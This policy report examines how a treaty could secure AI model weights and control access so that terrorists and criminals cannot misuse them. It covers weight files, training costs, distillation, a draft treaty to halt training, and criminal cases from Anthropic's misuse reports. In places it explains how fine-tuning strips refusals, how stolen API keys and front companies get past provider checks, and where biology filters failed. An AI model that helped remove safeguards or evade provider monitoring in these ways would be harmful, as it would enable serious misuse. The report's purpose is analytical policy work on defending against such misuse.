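# Securing Model Weights and Controlling Access to AI Models by Treaty, to Prevent Misuse by Non-State Actors

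## What model weights are and what a treaty regulates

Controls on model weights and on access to AI models are rules meant to keep terrorists, criminals and other private groups from using the most capable AI systems to do harm. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing hardware can run the model. The idea of an international agreement on such controls gained prominence in May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol on good practice in AI, meant "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the two presidents had agreed to open a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges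 US to work with China to promote AI governance*. By November Bessent was describing a direct line for reporting serious incidents (Report, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026, in Russian).

Such a protocol could regulate possession or use, since to "get a hold of" a model can mean to possess the file or to use a model that somebody else runs. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* describes the aim as keeping bad actors from exploiting the strongest models, which concerns use, since a person can exploit a model without possessing the file. Officials were worried at the time about Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic had withheld from public release because hackers might exploit it. A criminal could gain access to a model like that with a stolen password or a stolen file, and a rule against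 one would do little to prevent the other.

Bessent later told a committee of Congress that he wanted more open AI models, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Anyone can obtain an open model, so this aim conflicts with his earlier one unless "these models" refers to a narrower class.

### A trained model as a file

The models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output counts in the next unit's sum. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes training as repeated adjustment of these weights. The network produces an output for an example, an algorithm measures the error, and the weights are changed slightly to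 reduce it. After billions or trillions of examples, the developer stops and saves the weights in a file. No single number in that file stands for a fact or rule that someone could find and delete.

Running the model is a separate process called inference. A computer loads the file, converts the user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers and converts the result back into text. Inference does not change the weights, so the model does not degrade with use, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

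The two activities differ enormously in what they take. Bengio and colleagues put the first and heaviest stage of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller efforts are still large. The developers of a Korean model with 688 billion weights planned that stage around 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which comes to nearly a century of work for a single chip. Someone who already has the file skips all of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that describes the Chinese company's largest published model, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as a compatible machine. That is costly equipment, and models that reason at length before they answer need more computing at the time of use than older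 ones did. But it is equipment that an organisation can buy or rent, where a frontier training run is an industrial project. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time.)

The size of the file follows from a multiplication: the number of weights times the bytes that each one occupies. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) lists models with one trillion weights, or parameters, as engineers usually say. At one byte each, that makes

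1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte,

which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. An internet line that carries one gigabit per second moves it in about two and a quarter hours. At two bytes per weight the file doubles, and at half a byte it halves. Developers increasingly choose the coarser formats because they save memory: Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but stores them at four bits, or half a byte, so the same arithmetic gives only about 1.4 terabytes. Kimi K3 also activates just 104 billion of its weights at each step, which saves computation. It does not shrink the file, since any of the others may come into play at the next step.

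Anyone who holds the file can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a small amount of data. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did and produces a new file with somewhat different numbers. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and others can use it to remove those refusals.

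This affects safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse harmful requests or alert the provider to them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, content filters and other software. Trained refusals are in the weights and are copied with the file, but filters and monitoring are part of the surrounding system, so someone who takes only the weights does not get them.

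### Four routes to a model

People ordinarily use a model through hosted access, in which the model runs on the machines of the provider or a cloud partner and the user never holds the weights. Bengio and colleagues limit the term to use through a particular application, such as a chatbot, and treat programming interfaces, through which a customer's software sends requests to the model, as a separate level of access. This report uses it for both, and for services that let a customer fine-tune a model on the provider's machines, because in all of these a company stands between the user and the weights. That company can read requests, block them, close accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once. In 2026, Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight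 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Safeguards are therefore in force under hosted access, but Bengio and colleagues find that people who try to get around them still succeed at a high rate.

A second way to get access to a model is to download weights that its developer has published. Such open-weight models are often loosely called open source, though most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already made. Developers also attach licences, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that these restrain anyone determined to ignore them. They cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

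Sources disagree about how well safeguards survive a download. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that on open-weight models they are "effectively meaningless". That seems a little too strong. Bengio and colleagues say that safeguards on these models are much easier to remove, but that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do so. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and this protection remains after a download. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, it withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. For the people Bessent had in mind, who are assumed to be motivated, Cappos is closer to the truth about trained refusals, and filters and monitoring are absent.

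Weights that a developer means to keep private can also get out, when an intruder copies them or an employee passes them on. The developer's security can then no longer prevent misuse. The thief can remove the model's refusals, just as someone who downloads an open model can, and the stolen model is probably more valuable, because closed models are on average more capable than open ones. If the thief keeps the file to himself, there is one unlawful holder, whom the police might in principle find. If he posts it online, the model becomes available to everyone. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but a company may not notice that its weights have been copied, or may notice and keep quiet.

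The remaining route, distillation, does not require taking the weights file. A developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Someone with hosted access sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers, and fine-tunes their own model on the pairs. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. The copyist needs a decent model to start from, and cannot surpass the best existing model by distillation alone. While the copyist is collecting answers, the teacher's provider may spot the pattern or withhold some of them. Once the student is trained, nobody else controls the copyist's access to it, and the copyist decides what safeguards it has.

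Bessent has called "distillation" a polite word for stealing, and Güldoğan (2026), in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, quotes his threat to sanction Chinese firms that distil models covertly and on an industrial scale. Even if this is theft, it is an unusual kind, because the provider keeps everything it had before. An inspection of its servers would find every copy of the weights in place.

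The routes also overlap. Many companies sell hosted access to open-weight models, but however carefully such a company screens its customers, anyone it turns away can download the weights.

### Who owes the duty, and over what

A treaty binds the states that join it. Companies such as Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and individuals such as someone holding a stolen weights file, have duties only if a state's own law imposes them. Suppose two governments promise each other that nobody in their territory will give frontier weights to terrorists. Each must then pass a law that sets out how companies must guard the weights, gives an agency the power to inspect, and punishes violators. Each government can mostly check only whether the other has done this, unless the treaty also allows foreign or international inspections. States that stay outside the treaty, and their companies, have no obligations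 under it.

Bessent may not have meant anything so formal. Diplomats use "protocol" for both binding treaties and shared procedures. In the same interview, he said the US would put its own best practices into AI models and then roll them out to the world, which sounds more like a shared procedure. Leaders can also agree on things without signing them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping on human involvement in military decisions that appears in no written statement from their talks.

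Within a state, the duty to guard weights naturally falls on the custodian, an organisation that holds a copy of a model's weights and can be held accountable for it. A developer is a custodian, and so is a cloud company that keeps a copy to run the model for customers. A customer who only sends in questions is not, because it holds no copy. A thief holds a copy but is not a custodian, because he hides from the law and can't be held to a duty of care. The concept is nearly useless for open-weight models, because a state could perhaps bind the known companies that have downloaded Kimi K3 but has no list of everyone else who did.

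If the duty covers only the original file, a custodian could escape it by fine-tuning the model slightly and calling the result something new. The definition therefore has to cover modified copies, and somebody has to be able to recognise them. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers are still working on methods for determining whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another.

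The useful meaning of "non-state actor" is a person or group that acts under no state's lawful authority, here chiefly terrorists and criminals. Read literally, the term also covers every private company, including those that built the models, but Bessent almost certainly did not mean to deny Anthropic access to Mythos. A ransomware gang easily fits the narrower meaning. A gang that an intelligence service secretly pays is harder to classify, because the service will deny the connection and the victim's government may be unable to prove it. If the connection is real, the gang's conduct is that of a state, and a treaty about non-state actors may not cover it. A registered company that distils a foreign rival's model is also hard to classify. It is private, and the rival's government may call it a thief, but it operates openly under its own country's law and aims to sell a product. A treaty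 would have to say whether such a company counts as a non-state actor, and the US and China might well disagree about that.

The regulated object of a treaty is the thing or activity that the treaty's duties apply to and that inspectors check. It is seldom the same as the treaty's aim. The aim of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, but its inspectors measure and count uranium and plutonium. Bessent named an aim but no regulated object.

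A treaty could regulate the chips that train and run AI models, the facilities that house the chips, training runs above a certain size, model weights, access to models, or some combination of these. If it regulated chips, inspectors would count them. If it regulated weights, inspectors would ask who holds copies and how well each holder guards them. If it regulated access, they would examine how providers choose and monitor their customers.

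## Why misuse depends on access and not on training

Terrorists and criminals use AI models but do not build frontier ones, so a treaty aimed at their misuse seems to have little to gain from counting chips or measuring training runs. That is the usual case for making weights and access the regulated object. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Terrorist and criminal groups cannot train a frontier model.
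2. A frontier model that somebody else has trained can give them a harmful capability that they would otherwise lack.
3. To gain that capability they must therefore reach such a model through hosted access, a download, stolen or leaked weights, or distillation.
4. Parties whom states can bind control those four routes.
5. A duty meant to prevent this misuse should therefore attach to weights and access.

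A philosophy paper, *Misalignment or misuse* (2025), takes a similar view of research that makes models do what their operators intend. It argues that how much this research increases the risk of misuse depends mainly on who can access the model, and so on how companies deploy it.

Whether a model gives a group a capability it lacked (premise 2) is an empirical question. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other available tools allow. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The argument requires only that some models provide uplift, but it supports duties only for those models, because guarding the weights of a harmless chatbot would not prevent any misuse.

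### The price of a frontier model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.) Most public estimates assume Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ of these a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ a second is a fair working rate. The run then takes

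5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours,

and at a rent of $2 per chip-hour it costs about $700 million.

Both the speed and the rent are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million, which implies a faster rate of about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume much slower rates for two Chinese companies, mostly between 15 and 35 per cent of the chip's peak. At 25 per cent, the Grok 4 run would cost $1.1 billion. The $2 rent was about right in January 2026 but soon became too low. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026) reports Silicon Data figures showing that the H100's rent rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a smaller rise of 35 per cent for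 the year. At $3 an hour, the run would cost a little over $1 billion. The cost was therefore somewhere between about $500 million and $1 billion, and newer models have probably cost more.

Several hundred dollars buys access to models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists. Training one costs about a million times as much.

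The full cost of developing a model would be more than $700 million, because that figure covers only the final training run. A developer first experiments at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu find that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. A newcomer could skip some of the experiments by copying what had worked for others, which would make the final run a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no strong conclusion from three companies.

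Getting enough chips is a further obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. A terrorist group with a billion dollars would still have to find someone willing to rent it that many chips for months, and such a large order would be conspicuous.

All this supports premise 1 for frontier models, but the support is weaker for smaller models because the cost of training falls in proportion to the size of the run. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At the same working rate, the costs compare as follows:

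| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (illustration) | 10²² | 7,000 | $14,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium model (illustration) | 10²⁴ | 700,000 | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million | $1 billion |

A successful ransomware gang could pay $7 million, but OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) assumed that an adversary would lack the expertise and computing to train a model of that level from scratch. At that price, the assumption depends mostly on a lack of expertise, and it probably holds for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier research, and few of them would work for a gang. But money can sometimes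 buy expertise, and training costs fall over time, so premise 1 eventually becomes false for any fixed level of capability.

### Models that a group could train for itself

Specialised biological models are the hardest case for the argument. They learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than a large part of the written web, and a useful one can take far less computing than a general-purpose model. Training one with 10²² operations costs about as much as a used car, and a wealthy group could still afford 10²⁴. Chan rates tools for designing viral vectors (viruses adapted to carry genes into cells) and for protein engineering as especially high-risk, because they might help somebody make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more often. A group that trained such a tool itself would not have used any of the four routes.

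Premise 1 technically holds in this case, because a biological design tool is not a general-purpose frontier model, but the conclusion needs qualifying. Duties on frontier weights and access would not cover these tools, so a treaty meant to prevent biological terrorism would need another measure for them. Michael O'Hanlon, in his reply to Chan, mentions screening the people who seek to use advanced tools for synthesising nucleic acids, the step at which a design on a computer becomes physical material. Such screening would work no matter who trained the model.

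The two kinds of model also help different people. A design tool is most useful to someone who already understands the biology and has a laboratory, whereas Chan worries that general-purpose models could guide a non-expert step by step through planning, materials and manufacture. A sect without trained biologists would therefore get more from a subscription to a general-purpose model than from its own design tool.

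The "must" in premise 3 is too strong, because a rich group could train a small general-purpose model itself. But it would have little reason to. With $1.4 million it could pay for 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of what went into gpt-oss-120b, so its model would be worse than one anyone can download for free. The group's incentives would change only if the downloadable models disappeared, and no treaty can make that happen.

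Fine-tuning seems to contradict the claim that misuse depends on access and not on training, because it is a form of training. Scher and colleagues include it in their definition of a training run. The OpenAI study describes two hostile uses of fine-tuning: training a model to stop refusing requests, and training it to be better at something dangerous, such as biology or hacking.

Fine-tuning takes worryingly little computing. Engineers usually estimate training at six operations per active weight for each token (a fragment of a word). Fine-tuning Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active weights, on a generous 100 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is some 43 chip-hours, or less than $100 at $2 an hour. The actual cost would be higher, since the group needs machines that can hold the whole model and will waste some attempts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management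 Framework* (2026) observes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models still takes resources and expertise, so the risk from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But the resources required are far smaller than a frontier developer's.

Fine-tuning a model requires either its weights or an account with a service that fine-tunes it for customers. In both cases, someone else has already done the expensive training on which the fine-tuning builds. The claim that misuse depends on access and not on training is therefore imprecise. Misuse depends on access to what someone else's training has produced, and that access may include the ability to train the model further. A company that checks who sends questions to its model but lets any customer fine-tune it leaves the more dangerous kind of access unchecked.

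### Where control ends

For most routes, Premise 4 holds only until somebody steals the weights, collects enough of the model's answers to distill it, or downloads the weights after publication. Only hosted access allows control to last as long as the model is in use. Zhang therefore draws the main boundary at publication.

When a company publishes a model's weights, it can also make the safeguards on its competitors' closed models a little less secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws it shares with a similar closed model, flaws that would be harder to find by studying the closed model alone.

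Premise 4 therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that parties whom states can bind control access to any model whose weights have not yet been published or leaked. The argument then supports duties covering closed models and the decision to publish, but very little for weights already on thousands of private computers. The premise also assumes that the states where the leading developers work join the agreement.

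### The case for stopping training instead

Even if the premises hold with these amendments, the conclusion follows only if regulating something else would not work better. Training is an obvious alternative, since nobody can misuse a model that was never trained.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published the most detailed draft treaty of this kind in November 2025. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, with inspectors from both countries at the site. Models trained before the agreement could receive at most 10²³ operations of further training. To enforce these limits, each state would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s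 into declared facilities open to monitoring. The treaty's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues say a halt would also be an effective tool against misuse.

There are good reasons to halt training. A model that does not exist cannot leak, so a halt does not depend on every custodian keeping a secret for decades. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), written by three of the draft's contributors, also argues that authorities could stop models from spreading by preventing their training. Chips are also easier to find than a terabyte file, which someone could carry past inspectors on a disk in their luggage. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and intelligence services can probably locate one with 10,000, though the search may become quite difficult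 below 100.

Access rules are also harder to rely on because developers cannot reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. They may discover that a model is dangerous only once it is on their servers. They must then guard it, and a single security failure may be enough to spread it permanently. If dangerous capabilities arise this way, limiting training is the more cautious choice.

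A halt on training would not delete the models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their limit of 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Grok 4 exceeds that limit five hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, some 34 times the limit, though the company's comments suggest it cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI also extrapolated that around 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. After a halt, terrorists could still use any existing model they can reach, so each model would need the same custody and customer checks as before.

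MIRI's researchers largely accept this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can feasibly prevent the use of openly released models, and that if a system capable of catastrophic harm already exists, governments must control its use as well as further training. Barnett and colleagues write that interventions specific to training would then be less relevant. They also find weight security, restricted access and limits on open release essential for most of the plans they examine. MIRI therefore agrees with advocates of access controls that weights should be guarded, but it also wants training stopped.

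The draft's limits on further training wouldn't help much here either. They are meant to stop large modifications of old models, and removing the refusals from Kimi K3, on the estimate above, takes less than a hundredth of the computing at which monitoring begins. Small biological models could also escape the limits. A training run just under 10²² operations would need no approval. It would take about a week on 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could legally stay outside monitored facilities. Above that level the draft has an advantage over access rules, because inspectors who see the training data might notice pathogen sequences in it. But the coalition could exempt medical technology, which includes many legitimate biological tools. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, allowed the same exemption, subject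 to a two-thirds vote.

However, the reply is much weaker when applied to future models. Access rules don't stop developers from building more dangerous models, and custodians must guard each new one indefinitely. If current models give terrorists little help and the next generation would give them a great deal, then most of the danger lies in models that a halt would prevent, and the risk of misuse alone is reason enough to want one. A halt would also make custody easier, because the number of models to guard would stop growing.

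It might not stop growing entirely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a limit on computing leaves developers free to improve through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, which makes their treaty more complete but much harder to agree on, and they admit that the political will does not exist. An access agreement requires less of the two governments, because neither has to give up its lead or its hope of gaining one. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the exchange with Chan, describes the objective as keeping non-state actors from the most dangerous capabilities without constraining either country's own AI development.

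Keeping terrorists and criminals away from dangerous models requires duties to secure weights and control access, with or without a halt. Whether to add a halt depends largely on how dangerous one expects future models to be, and on worries unrelated to non-state actors, such as loss of control.

### Cases that differ in one respect

A developer can keep a model with a dangerous capability inside its laboratory or publish the weights. The training is identical either way, so a rule based only on training must treat the two cases alike, even though the risk from outsiders is very different. A terrorist would need a thief or an accomplice to get weights kept in the laboratory, but only an internet connection and suitable hardware to use published ones. Anthropic faced this choice with Mythos, and withholding the model did not make it less capable.

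This comparison is the best evidence for the argument. It shows that access makes a difference once a dangerous model exists, but not that the developer should have trained the model. Some risk remains even if the model is kept inside a laboratory.

A comparison between a large model behind vetted access and a small one open to all is less clear, because the models differ in both size and access. If both were open, the larger one would probably be more capable, but fewer people could afford to run it. If both were behind the same vetting, a failure of that vetting would do more damage with the larger one. The original comparison depends on whether the small model is already capable enough for the harm in question. If it can't help anyone make a weapon, publishing it is harmless in that respect, and the vetted model is the one to worry about. But its openness outweighs its modest size if it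 can help, because no provider controls who uses it.

Small models may be closer to that point than their training budgets suggest. Zhang reports that on an OpenAI test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model of the time. The gap may be larger in practice, and a high score does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon. But the amount of computing used in training is evidently a poor guide to which models need guarding. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, and use computing because they cannot measure a model's capabilities before it is trained. Duties on weights and access have less of this difficulty because they begin once the model exists and somebody can test it before release. However, Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger,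 who told the Canadian House of Commons that tests can show a system to be dangerous but not that it is safe.

Finally, we can keep the model fixed and vary the person who wants it. Suppose a company sells vetted customers hosted access to a dangerous model and gives nobody outside the company the weights. Zhang proposes describing would-be attackers by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon.

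A wealthy sect has patience but perhaps little skill. It could afford any subscription and could rent enough chips to train a model well below the frontier. Its easiest route to a frontier model is to pose as a legitimate customer, perhaps through a front company with a plausible research programme. The provider's customer checks then matter most, and securing the weights would not help.

An employee of the laboratory needs no money or front company to get the weights. He may already have permission to handle them, and can copy them or pass them to somebody else. None of Zhang's six attributes quite describes this advantage, which comes from the employee's position. Customer checks do not apply to him, so the relevant duties fall to the custodian, who must limit how many people can access the file, require more than one person for sensitive operations, and detect a terabyte of data leaving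 the building.

A state-backed hacker has skill, time and an organisation behind him. He too wants the file, so the custodian's duties apply again, but at a much higher and more expensive standard. Unlike the others, he also strains premise 4, because the argument relies on states to bind the parties that control access, and here a state is paying for the break-in. If that state has signed the treaty, the theft may breach it. If it hasn't, the treaty does little for the victim beyond requiring its own companies to build better defences. The hacker may also keep a copy and sell it to criminals.

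If the company published the weights, most of these differences would disappear. The employee's position and the hacker's skill at breaking in would no longer give them an advantage, and the sect would need only the hardware and someone able to run the model.

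## What criminals and terrorists have done with AI models

Most of the criminals in the public record used models hosted by a provider, either through their own accounts or with API keys stolen from paying customers. They did not train or steal a model. An API key is a long password to a provider's programming interface, and the provider bills the key's owner. There is much less evidence about terrorists.

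The fullest report on criminal and terrorist misuse of AI models is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas that include hacking, fraud, biology and conventional weapons. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. Account bans give a rough idea of how common misuse is. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. About two-thirds of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These accounts may belong to fewer than 832 people, because some operators run hundreds of accounts.

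### Extortion, intrusion and fraud

An earlier report with the same title, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes a large-scale extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also describes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

Anthropic attributes several very large thefts among the 2026 cases to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a software company and from there extracted the data of about 200 customers. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by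 itself, did nearly all the work.

A Russian-speaking extortionist stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The extortionist then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. This is the criminal case closest to the worry behind the US-Chinese protocol, because the criminal was looking for a model that the public could not use.

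The models mostly supplied labour, and did the work fast. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But by Anthropic's own account, the attacks were of familiar kinds, people still chose the targets, and criminals were already searching the internet for weak systems before they had AI. Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Nobody knows how much the ShinyHunters affiliates would have stolen without Claude.

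Better evidence comes from people who lacked a team or the necessary skill, such as the ransomware seller. Another example is a lone French-speaking activist who broke into European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and built a search engine for exposing people tied to a political movement he opposed. He worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so his traffic looked like that of the keys' owners. Even here, investigators relied on their own judgement to compare what he did with what he could have done alone.

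The main cases sort as follows by actor and by route to the model. All of them come from Anthropic's 2026 report.

| Actor | Case | Route to the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Hosted, partly on victims' keys | Mass data theft and extortion |
| Criminal | Russian-speaking extortionist | Hosted, then on stolen keys | Data theft; failed attempts to reach an unreleased model |
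| Criminal | Chinese studio with over 20 deceptive dating apps | Hosted, through resellers | AI personas posed as people to at least 25,000 users in two weeks |
| Political | Lone French-speaking activist | Hosted, on stolen keys | Entry to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Unclear | Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Hosted | One rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Unclear | Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | Hosted | About 50 organisations targeted |
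| Unclear | Russian freelancers building a drone swarm | Hosted, plus a small model on the drone | Software tested in simulation and on real circuit boards |
| State-linked | Russian espionage group | Hosted | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| State-linked | Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Hosted for the design, local models in the product | A surveillance system for about 25 million SIM cards |

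The actors marked as unclear are hard to class as state or non-state. The Russian drone builders claimed to have money from their defence ministry. Anthropic could not verify this, and judged them to be a freelance team rather than a state body. The Chinese-speaking hackers gathered material that matched a state's intelligence priorities, but one of them was still applying for jobs at a security company.

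### An armed group in Yemen

The case nearest to terrorism was in Yemen. According to Anthropic, a cell in the north of the country used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. The company's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

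Anthropic does not name the group. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* infers from the details that it was the Houthi movement, which the United States has designated a terrorist organisation. If so, the group is unusual among terrorist organisations because it holds territory and runs a government there. The cell already had engineers and hardware, so its experience is weak evidence of whether a chatbot could turn a small group with neither into a threat.

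Anthropic's summary of the actors in its report lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but no terrorist organisations. This is only weak evidence that terrorists are not using models, because someone who asks a chatbot a few questions before an attack needs no stolen keys and generates very little traffic. Police are more likely to find those questions on the attacker's phone than a provider is to include them in a report on its most striking cases.

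### The five biological cases

The biological cases attracted the most alarming headlines. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* said the company had disrupted "potential plots" by scientists. Anthropic itself calls the people involved working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It withholds their names because identifying them could put them in danger.

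Three of the cases concern viruses:

- A grant application proposed research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, which came through a reseller's platform.
- A researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models pushed this person onto Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical.
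- A customer had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

The other two concern venoms and toxins, which can be used to develop painkillers as well as poisons. The filters barely interfered with either project, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, and both projects were expert work on new compounds.

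Anthropic says in the same report that it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable potential for misuse.

These cases have limited relevance to a treaty about non-state actors, since most of the scientists seem to have worked in state laboratories or state-supported programmes. But they show that a provider can learn little about a user's intent from requests alone. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody like a comic-book villain. A wealthy sect that posed as a vaccine company would presumably not reveal its intent in its requests either.

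### Uplift in the laboratory

Unlike case histories, a randomised trial can measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

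Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

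The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect on this measure. With five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13, or 17 per cent, to pass the usual threshold of statistical significance, so even a doubling of the success rate could have gone undetected. Hong and colleagues put the ratio between the two groups' success rates anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

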